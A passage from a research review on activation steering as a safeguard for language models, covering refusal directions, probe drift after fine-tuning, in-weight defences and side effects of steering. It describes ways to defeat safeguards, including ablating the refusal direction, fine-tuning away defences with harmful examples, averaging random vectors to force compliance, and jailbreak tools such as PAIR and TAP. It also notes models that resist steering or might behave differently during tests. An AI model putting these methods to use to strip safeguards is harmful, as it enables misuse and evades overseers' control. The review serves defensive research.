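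The choice of layer matters too. In Chua and colleagues' tests, the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly independent by layer 27. Wu and colleagues extracted their directions differently and got different results for the early layers, but both studies found the separation deep in the model. To address this, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that each signal activates the other. This reduced the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level on both main models, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so it isn't steering.

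### How many directions control refusal?

Arditi and colleagues had found one direction that largely governed refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more by training directions with gradients. They looked for a direction that caused refusals when added and that, when removed, permitted harmful answers but had little effect on harmless prompts. They then searched for cones in which every direction should control refusal. A cone contains all combinations of a few basic directions with no negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

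Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing one left the strength of the others unchanged at every layer, and they found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together disabled refusal more often, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the usual single direction. Hostile text could weaken at least one of them, and text optimised to do so got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. An edit that strengthens one direction may therefore leave others open to attack, but the team didn't test whether strengthening one makes up for the loss of another. They also trained all the directions on the same target replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they appear.

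*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) supports the simpler picture for dangerous requests. Wang and colleagues tested how many directions an operator needs to both cause and suppress refusal. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and adding more helped little. Several different single directions worked about equally well. This is compatible with Wollschläger and colleagues' result, since a model can have many directions that control refusal, each sufficient for ordinary harmful requests.

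But the same study found that even five directions together didn't reliably control refusals unrelated to safety, such as when a system prompt tells the model to decline every request. Many company policies are closer to this kind of refusal, including a rule that a bank's assistant must not discuss competitors' products. A vector that works well for weapons questions may not work for such a rule, so the operator would have to test the vector on that rule separately.

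In reasoning models, the written reasoning may be another route to a decision. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's decision to refuse depends partly on its written reasoning, which can counteract an edit to the model's activations.

### Models that recover from steering

Steered models sometimes go off topic and then correct themselves while the steering is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) call this endogenous steering resistance in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They gave five models 38 prompts asking for explanations of ordinary things, while steering the models toward an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They set each steering strength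 so that the model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. They then used a language model to identify explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and to score each attempt.

In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it toward body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0, and the second scored 75 despite a stray reference to a law of optics.

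Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 unsteered replies contained a restart. When steered with vectors made from Wikipedia text, Llama-3.3-70B improved its answer at a similar rate (3.6%), so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Only one large model showed the effect clearly, and the results don't separate the influence of size from that of training or design.

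McKenzie and colleagues then searched for features involved in the recovery. They found 26 candidates by comparing the model's activations on questions paired with their own answers and on questions paired with answers to something else. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features of similar strength to zero didn't reduce it. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features cut recoveries by 30 to 45%. The features contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still occurred without them, and the researchers don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

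Two more controls tested whether the model was just reading its own text. An unsteered copy given the beginning of an off-topic reply restarted 7 to 13.5% of the time and nearly always succeeded when it did. In the matching test, the steered model restarted only 2 to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases. The text alone is therefore enough for a model to notice the problem.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a correction. Under continued steering, text written with no helpful lead-in scored 8.7 for relevance, text that followed an on-topic passage of matching length scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. The on-topic passage therefore accounts for about half of the improvement from 8.7 to 54.5. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something inside the model.

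This matters for a safeguard because the model has no obvious way to tell a protective edit from a harmful one. It might begin a refusal under steering, say it had made a mistake and then answer. The researchers didn't test this, since they steered only toward irrelevant topics, and they list safety-related steering as an open question. The 3.8% recovery rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a safety vector would fail. But telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%, and a user could easily write such an instruction.

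### Detecting an edit doesn't help a model resist it

If models can learn to notice steering, they might also learn to resist it. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. On 121 concepts absent from training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the edits and named the concept in 71.2%, with no false alarms on unedited inputs. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1%. Even after training, detection nearly disappeared for vectors that pointed in very different directions from those used in training.

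The researchers then steered the models toward wrong answers on 150 factual questions. The trained models gave the wrong answer more often than the original models did.

| Model | Steered to the wrong answer before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
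| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Part of the increase arises because the original models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which doesn't count as the targeted wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. At the highest dose, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The fine-tuning also weakened safety in general. Without steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original.

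This is mildly reassuring for a defender, because being able to report a safety edit doesn't let a model escape it. But these models were trained only to report edits. A model trained to counteract edits might be better at resisting them, and one that can detect when a safeguard is active could also behave differently during tests.

### Harm spread over several requests

Some harm doesn't appear in any single forward pass, as in the mosaic attacks that Glukhov and colleagues described. A person preparing a fraud could ask for a polite letter in the style of a bank in one conversation, a list of common customer worries in another and a translation in a third. Steering the model to refuse such requests would also make it refuse many honest users.

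Within one conversation, the model processes earlier messages along with the new one, so its activations could in principle represent a user's overall plan. Separate conversations usually share no information, and the steering hook applies the same vector to each without a record of the others. Connecting the conversations is even harder when someone uses several accounts or several companies' models.

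Agents raise a similar problem when two permitted steps, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing an outsider, together disclose the file's contents. The protocol in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* labels what the agent reads and checks for the label when the agent later sends something. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* argues more generally that a system should observe every step, including harmless ones, because later decisions need the record of earlier steps.

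A developer could give a steering safeguard a memory too, such as a risk score for each user, and steer more strongly as the score rises. The memory and the rule for using it would be ordinary software outside the model, and steering would only be the response. Lin and colleagues' defence already uses fixed rules for long conversations. Event monitors also have limits, since they can't connect requests from unlinked accounts or judge exactly when a set of innocent texts adds up to a fraud.

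### The case for partial coverage

A defender of steering can fairly reply that no safeguard catches everything and that an imperfect one still prevents harm in ordinary use. Suppose a model complies with 200 of 1,000 harmful requests. After the operator adds a steering edit, the model refuses 150 of those 200 but complies with 10 others that it used to refuse. It now complies with 60 requests in total, and if future requests resemble the sample, steering will prevent most of the harm.

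The reduction may not hold against an attacker, who can search for the 60 requests that still work and repeat them. Steering can also create a harmful reply that the unsteered model would not have written, as it did with the 10 in this example. When an output filter misses a harmful reply, by contrast, the user receives what the model would have written anyway. Testers should therefore run each request with and without the edit and report how many outcomes became worse, because the average doesn't show this.

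Anderson's rule requires that whatever handles the decisions steering doesn't control be tamper-proof and verifiable. For the remaining 60 requests, the model's only internal protection is its training, which failed on 50 of them before the operator added the edit.

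## Does a steering safeguard survive fine-tuning and access to the weights?

Whether a steering safeguard survives depends on who is trying to remove it. Ordinary users can't reach the steering hook on a well-run server. Customers who fine-tune the model can't reach it either, but their training changes the activations that the hook reads and edits, so it may stop working properly without anyone noticing. The hook gives no protection once someone has downloaded the weights and runs the model on their own computer. An insider or a careless engineer can also leave the hook out of a deployment, and the model will still write fluent text without it.

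### Users and authors of outside content

People who can only send text to a model, including those who plant instructions in a web page, can't change the vector, the steering strength or the hook. This assumes the operator blocks public requests from setting the steering strength, which Ko and colleagues' plug-in would otherwise allow.

Neither party can tamper with the hook, but both could still look for text that weakens the edit, as Russinovich did when he attacked his own defence.

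### A customer who fine-tunes the model

A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer usually still controls the server, so the steering hook can run on every request to the customer's copy. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter.

Even if the hook still works, fine-tuning may have made the model too willing to comply for the edit to overcome. Suppose that for some harmful request *m(x)*, the refusal logit minus the compliance logit, is −1 without steering. If the edit adds 5, the model refuses with a margin of 4. If fine-tuning lowers the unsteered *m(x)* to −8 and the edit still adds 5, the result is −3 and the model complies.

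Leaving the hook on during training would make a malicious customer's attack easier. A fixed edit adds the same αd to every activation it touches, so training on harmful answers would reward the adapter for adding something close to −αd, which cancels the edit. With the hook off, training provides no information about the edit, though it can still change the model enough to overwhelm it. The studies below did not train a model with the hook on, so they can't show how many examples either attack would need.

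### What fine-tuning does to a gate

A gated safeguard also depends on its detector. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and ran the unchanged probes again. Each probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt. Three kinds of probe were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, and high-stakes situations, and a fourth to distinguish requests that deserve a refusal from harmless ones that resemble them.

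Duan trained each kind of probe at six layers, on five different samples of the training data, and tested up to 12 updates per model. This gave 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, training sample and update to test. Some updates were quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run. The others were LoRA fine-tuning, with the adapter kept separate or merged into the weights, and QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model.

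A fall in AUC of at least 0.05 counted as a large drop, and a probe whose AUC ended below 0.70 counted as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Large drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The two LoRA rows are almost identical, so the damage comes from the new weights, not from how the server loads them. The 720 cells in each LoRA row come from only three adapters on each of two models, so the effective sample is smaller than 720. Even so, the difference between LoRA and quantization is very large, and it appeared in both models.

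The frequency of large drops also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, large drops affected 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may explain part of the 57.1%. But the refusal probes stayed fairly stable even though other fine-tuning targeted refusal.

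AUC probably understates the problem for a working gate, which has to catch harmful prompts without raising many false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of targets caught by the median high-stakes probe fell by 11.7 percentage points after an update, although its AUC fell by only 0.014. AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold. If fine-tuning raised every prompt's score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but a gate with its old threshold would flag more prompts.

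Most of the information survives. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. Another repair needs no labelled examples. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In a separate test, 111 of 216 cells needed repair, and this method repaired all 111.

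The pass mark was lenient (a probe had to regain half its lost AUC or finish above 0.70), but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The operator has to know that a repair is due, because a stale probe still produces scores and gives no error.

These findings apply directly to any gate that reads activations, although both models were small and none of the training was hostile. They apply to steering vectors only by analogy, because a direction that detects a behaviour well may not control it. The map might also help transfer an old vector to the new model, but Duan did not test this.

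### How far the refusal direction moves

Two other studies measured how fine-tuning affects refusal itself. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained three chat models on 6,659 reasoning exercises and 10,000 ordinary dialogues, recomputing the refusal direction during training and comparing it with the original. The direction drifted in all three models. The drift was fastest during the first pass through the data and always strong in the deeper layers.

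The models also became much easier to attack. The last column of this table shows the result when the researchers added 1,000 safety examples and a penalty for changes along the original refusal direction. They applied the penalty most strongly early in training.

| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty and safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 12.9% |
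| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 17.6% |

These rates count every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so they may be too high. But a language model judge also rated Llama 2's replies as more harmful, with the average score rising from 1.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The penalty's effect is evidence that drift causes some of the damage. On Llama 2, safety examples alone reduced attack success to 35.3%, and the penalty alone reduced it to 20.5%. Neither reduced accuracy on the reasoning task. When Du and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into the data for Llama 2, attack success was 67.1% with ordinary training and 15.2% with both the penalty and safety examples. A provider that runs the training can apply such a penalty when customers fine-tune, which would probably also help keep an existing steering vector usable.

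Drift matters because the hook keeps pushing in the old direction. If the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.8, a push of 5 along the old one moves the activation by only 4 along the new one. It also moves it by 3 at right angles to the new direction, which might do nothing or might damage the text. This arithmetic assumes that the newly computed direction now controls refusal, which is not always true.

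*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked a related measure in Llama-3.1-8B, the alignment between harmful prompts' activations and the original refusal directions. Over 1,000 training steps, this alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while attack success rose from 7% to 41%. Of the five layers measured, layer 16 changed most, and an operator might well steer in that range. Chua and colleagues, for example, used layers 15 to 23 when they applied Lee and colleagues' conditional steering to the same model.

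Attacks succeeded at similar rates, between 33% and 40%, whether Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on mathematics, medical questions or general instructions. After fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples, the success rate was between 69% and 75%.

Neither study ran a hook. The results show that a hook would have to make up for a much weaker tendency to refuse, using a vector that fits the model less well. They don't show how effective it would still be, and the earlier evidence is mixed. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector still worked on a copy of the model fine-tuned on risky financial data, but Panickssery and colleagues found that a refusal vector made a fine-tuned model refuse less.

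### Refitting the safeguard after each update

A defender of steering can argue that these failures aren't permanent, because the provider can compute a new vector whenever the model changes. There is good evidence that steering can restore refusals. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to repair five versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 that had lost some of their safety through fine-tuning for medicine, law or finance.

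Their method, SPECTRA, changes weights instead of installing a hook, but they prove that it is equivalent to a form of steering. If *h* is the output of an edited weight matrix and *r* is the refusal direction from the original model, the new output is

h′ = h + βr, where β = α rᵀΠh

Π keeps only the part of *h* along the directions most active on harmful prompts. The dose β is therefore meant to be large for harmful prompts and close to zero for harmless ones, without a separate detector.

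The repair helped some models a lot and others only slightly. On the finance version of Gemma 2, the success rate for harmful financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, and the rate for a gradient-based jailbreak fell from 66% to 1%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.3 percentage points. On the finance version of Llama 2, the same jailbreak's success rate fell from 62% to 47%, and two other attacks succeeded as often as before.

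Computing a fresh vector may not be the best repair. Chhabra and colleagues compared several choices on the medical version of Llama 2, using a simpler edit without Π. They took one direction from the original model and another from the fine-tuned model, each with the layer where it had worked best.

| Direction | Layer | Success of the gradient-based jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | None | 31% |
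| From the fine-tuned model | Best layer in the fine-tuned model | 25% |
| From the original model | Best layer in the original model | 20% |
| From the original model | Best layer in the fine-tuned model | 4% |

The old direction worked best, but only at the new layer. The researchers' explanation is that an edit along the old direction responds much more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones at the point where the reply begins, while an edit along the new direction responds almost equally to both. This is one comparison on one model, so it doesn't show that old directions are generally better, but it is reason for a provider to test directions and layers separately instead of rerunning the original procedure and trusting the result.

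A vector can also keep part of its effect when it moves between related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved mathematical reasoning in fine-tuned models gave the base model 28% to 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors. A provider would need vectors to transfer in the other direction, from the base model to fine-tuned models, and the experiment did not involve safety.

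Steering at run time did badly on the same five fine-tuned models. When Chhabra and colleagues added a fixed refusal vector, refusals of harmless requests rose by 89 to 99 percentage points. When they used Lee and colleagues' conditional steering, these refusals rose by 56 to 66 points, although Lee and colleagues had measured increases of only about two points on their own models. Researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so fine-tuning may not be the main cause of the gap. Either way, an operator can't assume that a gate's published error rate will hold on a different model.

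Refitting also takes work, because a provider with a thousand fine-tuned models needs a tested vector, layer, dose and threshold for each, and has to load the right set every time. Duan found a way to reduce the testing by predicting which probes an update is likely to spoil. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, using the predictions to choose them identified up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods did. The predictions help a provider decide what to test first, but Duan warns against using them in place of the tests.

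A hostile customer is harder to deal with, because refitting the safeguard works only if the model still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Duan's retrained probes show that this difference usually survives ordinary fine-tuning, but a hostile customer could choose training examples that weaken it.

### Someone who holds the weights

Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the steering hook, so steering on a developer's own server does not make released copies safer.

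Some researchers have therefore tried to build defences into the weights, so that the protection comes with the model and resists harmful training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these defences on four open models by fine-tuning each defended model on harmful examples for longer than the defences' designers typically had.

In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most aggressive runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and an undefended model finished at 0.528.

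One defence did hold on a model called Zephyr, keeping harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable from the start, with an average test score of 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended one. In some other runs, the attack succeeded but also damaged the model's general abilities, which makes the result less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with a single dataset. Even so, they make a strong general argument that the defender has to commit to a defence before release, and the attacker can then train for as long as they like.

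Chua and colleagues reported the same weakness in their own method, which trains a model to link recognising harm with refusing. An attacker with the weights could break it with roughly 160 harmful examples. They think this is because the method changes only a narrow part of the model's activations. That keeps its side effects small but also makes the change easier to undo.

A steering edit built into the weights is narrower still. SPECTRA adds a change to each edited matrix that writes only along the refusal direction *r*. Suppose an attacker uses Arditi and colleagues' method to remove *r* from the edited matrix *W*′. If *r* has length 1,

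(I − rrᵀ)W′ = (I − rrᵀ)(W + α rrᵀW̃) = (I − rrᵀ)W

where *W* is the matrix before the repair and *W̃* is ΠW. The repair disappears completely, and the attacker ends up with the same matrix as if nobody had made it. Anyone with the original model can compute *r*.

These attacks on a private copy don't change a hook on the provider's server. Someone with a copy can use it to test prompts before sending them to the provider, but training it doesn't affect the model the provider serves. This is the advantage of a server-side hook over a defence in the weights, and it lasts only while the provider controls which weights the server loads. If a company hosts models uploaded by its customers, its hook runs on weights that an attacker could have trained for any length of time, perhaps with a copy of the hook switched on.

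### Insiders, faulty deployments and proof that the hook ran

A server can lose its hook by accident. An engineer might restart it without the plug-in, or an update to the inference engine might rename a layer so that the hook no longer attaches. The model would still appear to work normally to users. To guard against this, the operator can make the server refuse all requests until the hook has loaded and passed a test. For a fixed edit, a simple test is to check that the activation just after the hook differs from the activation just before it by exactly αd.

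Such tests help against accidents. An insider who can change the hook can probably change the test too, so the operator also needs to limit who can change either one and require a second person to approve each change.

Outside parties, such as a customer or a regulator, may want proof that doesn't rely on the operator's word. Remote attestation could provide it. Secure hardware in the server computes a digest, a short code derived from the software it has loaded, and signs it. The outside party then compares the digest with that of an approved version. To cover steering, the digest would have to include the hook, the vector and the settings as well as the engine and the weights, so that even reversing the vector's sign would change it. However, if individual requests can change the dose, the digest proves little, so the approved software would have to reject such changes or include them in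 a signed record of each request.

Attestation shows which software a server loaded. Verifiable inference is meant to show that a particular reply came from a particular computation, either through a cryptographic proof or by having an auditor repeat the computation. A steering edit should be easy to include in either check, since it adds only a few simple operations to a very large calculation. If the safeguard has a gate that leaves most harmless requests unedited, auditors who repeat a sample of requests would need to include some that trigger the gate, because only those would reveal a missing hook.

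Either kind of proof would show that the edit took place, but not that it made the model refuse. Both also depend on whoever approves the reference version. An insider with that authority could approve a useless vector, much as Anderson's panel feared that a builder might leave a trapdoor in the security code.

Chhabra and colleagues put the edit into the weights, so there is no separate component that an operator could forget to deploy. The operator only has to check that the server loaded the right weights. But this works only for edits that apply the same rule to every token. Russinovich's defence edits only tool results, so the operator would still have to run and protect the software that marks where each result begins and ends.

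## Does steering damage good behaviour or open new weaknesses?

Steering often does both. A steering edit can make the model worse at harmless work or weaken its existing refusals, whereas a transparent safeguard would leave acceptable behaviour unchanged. Most of the evidence on weakened refusals comes from edits with no safety purpose, such as those that make a model write in a particular format, but an operator may well run such edits on a model that a steering safeguard protects.

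### Random directions can weaken refusals

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that steering models in random directions raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. They tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They added each direction at a single layer, to every token of the prompt and reply except special formatting tokens. Another language model judged the replies, counting nonsense as safe.

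In the largest test, the team tried 1,000 random directions on every request. Llama3-8B complied in 17% of cases overall, ranging from 6% for requests for expert advice to 27% for requests about malware and hacking. Qwen2.5-7B complied in 10%.

These edits were very strong, with each added vector 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average activation at that layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given activation, so the shortest of these vectors turns an activation by about 37 degrees and the longest by about 63. An operator who uses the weakest edit that works would probably do less damage.

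Directions with a known meaning were no safer. Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that McKenzie and colleagues used to find their steering directions. The model complied in 11% of cases, and 668 of the features made it comply with at least five of the 100 requests. The most effective feature, labelled "brand identity", worked on 49. When the team applied this feature through a public steering service at the default settings, the model wrote a scam email asking for a social security number. A feature that worked on one request usually failed on others, so a short safety test could easily miss the problem.

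A user who can choose the steering vector could exploit this. The team averaged 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with the same request it otherwise refused, then tried the average on the other 99 requests. Compared with ordinary random vectors, compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and doubled to 50.4% on Llama3-70B, but fell on Qwen2.5-32B. The attacker needs only control of the steering settings, not access to the weights, which is a strong reason not to accept those settings from public requests.

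Disturbing a model's activations doesn't always make the model easier to attack. Russinovich tested random directions of matched strength as a control for CounterSteer, and they never raised the success rate of injected instructions. However, his edits changed only the activations for tool results and preserved each activation's magnitude, and his attacks used hidden instructions rather than open requests for harmful help.

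### Steering for helpfulness or JSON

Few operators would steer in a random direction, but many might want a model that refuses fewer harmless questions or reliably writes JSON, a standard data format. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of steering in *Steering Externalities*, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They made a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply. They made the JSON vector by comparing activations on 400 requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. The attackers could only send prompts, not control the steering.

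Both steering vectors worked as intended. Valid JSON output rose by 6 to 13 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests fell on all three models. But the models also complied with harmful requests more often, even undisguised ones. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B with the compliance vector, and from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B with the JSON vector.

Automated jailbreaks also became more effective, as the following results for Llama-2-7B show. The CoP attack combines several persuasive strategies, PAIR rewrites a prompt in response to the model's answers, and TAP explores many rewritten versions at once.

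| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The PAIR result for JSON is weak evidence by itself because the difference is only two requests, but the CoP result is much stronger. The compliance vector also raised CoP's success rate against gpt-oss-20b, one of the models CounterSteer protects, from 62% to 84% across 50 requests.

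A vector for compliance would be expected to weaken refusals, but it is less obvious why a vector for JSON output does. Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' probabilities for each token and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the reply, which largely determine whether a model refuses. A reply that begins with an opening brace has already started to answer, so it is less likely to become a refusal than one that begins with "Sorry". Steering also moved the activations for harmful prompts closer to those for harmless ones.

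As a simple remedy, the team built a new vector for Llama-3-8B from 50 harmless instructions paired with compliance and 50 harmful ones paired with refusal. Undisguised harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time with the new vector, 36% with the original compliance vector and 4% without steering. For CoP, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests, from 2% to 1%. It therefore removed most of the damage with almost no downside, although the team describes the test as preliminary.

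### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation that covers many kinds of vector. They used Panickssery and colleagues' method to make vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then attacked six steered models with two simple prompt templates. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

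A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering toward it affected attacks. Steering toward sycophancy generally made attacks easier, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them harder. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction was a much better predictor. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction and less often with vectors that pointed partly along it.

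For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating this similarity to the change in attack success per unit of steering strength. On Qwen2.5-7B the slope was about −125, so the line predicts that a vector with a cosine similarity 0.1 lower than another's will raise attack success by about 12.5 percentage points more per unit of strength. The similarity explained between 85% and 91% of the variation in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. These figures come from the attack template that showed the clearest effect.

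Overlap with the refusal direction also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. A self-awareness vector that pointed against the refusal direction reduced these mistaken refusals, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights that pointed along it increased them sharply. A safeguard that steers directly along the refusal direction overlaps with it completely, so it is likely to cause some mistaken refusals unless a gate or a more selective edit prevents them.

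To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues subtracted each steering vector's component along the refusal direction before using the vector. This reduced the change in attack success by only 15 to 25% on the five larger models and 11% on Qwen2.5-3B, so the overlap is a good warning sign but only part of the cause. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that later layers may recreate the subtracted component.

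### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got much better results by searching for the direction to remove. Their method is called Constrained Ablation for Safe STeering (CAST). Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering, also called CAST, decides when to apply a refusal vector, whereas Li and Kasneci's method repairs a vector made for another purpose.

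The repair uses the same subtraction as before, but finds the direction by gradient descent. The goal is to keep words such as "cannot" at least as likely on harmful prompts as they are without steering. The repaired vector must also have nearly the same effect on the target trait as the original, and must not make refusals of harmless prompts more likely. If a candidate breaks either of these constraints, that constraint gets more weight in the next step.

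They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness under seven kinds of attack. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst case in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
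| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

On average, the learned repair reversed about 93% of the increase on Llama and more than all of it on the two Qwen models. It also worked against three attack methods not used in the search. The repaired vectors had 105% of the original effect on the target trait on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of borderline but harmless prompts rose at most 3.2 percentage points above the unsteered rate.

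Both constraints are necessary. Without them, the search on Llama found a vector that helped the model resist attacks but raised mistaken refusals by 50 percentage points. The evidence is limited to three medium-sized models and to traits that Li and Kasneci chose partly because steering controls them well. Still, the result shows that much of the safety damage from steering for other purposes is avoidable, though an operator would have to repair each vector separately and test it together with any safety edit on the same model.

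### Choosing the least disruptive edit

Another approach leaves the target direction alone and looks for the least harmful way to reach it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start with an activation *h* and require the new activation *x* to have the same length and a chosen cosine similarity to the target direction. Many activations satisfy both conditions. Their method, COAST, looks for the one with the smallest value of

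(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

The matrix Σ comes from activations on ordinary text, and it gives a larger penalty to movement along directions that such text uses heavily. If Σ gives one direction a weight of 9 and another a weight of 1, moving an activation one unit along the first incurs nine times the penalty of moving it one unit along the second. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six ability tests fell as this penalty rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

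COAST's accuracy was up to 20% better than plain vector addition's when both steered the model equally successfully. But most of this gain doesn't seem to depend on the matrix. If changes in all directions are penalised equally, the best edit is a simple rotation toward the target, known as Slerp. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's accuracy was within about 0.3 percentage points of Slerp's on all four models, and slightly lower on two.

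These experiments steered models toward harmful compliance and measured how well the models kept their other abilities, so they don't show that COAST prevents accidental damage to refusals. COAST lets an operator give extra weight to particular directions, so it could in principle protect the refusal direction, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Lost ability

An edit that leaves refusals intact can still make the model less capable. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how much steering is possible within a fixed limit on lost accuracy. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in both directions on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, for a total of 56 combinations. For each combination, he looked for the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses within the limit on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. He then tested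 that same strength on new questions.

| Permitted loss on each test | Combinations with a usable dose | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

Under the strictest limit, only 9 of the original 56 combinations passed both stages. Some of the failures may reflect statistical uncertainty, because Raj counted an edit as safe only if the lower end of its confidence interval was within the limit.

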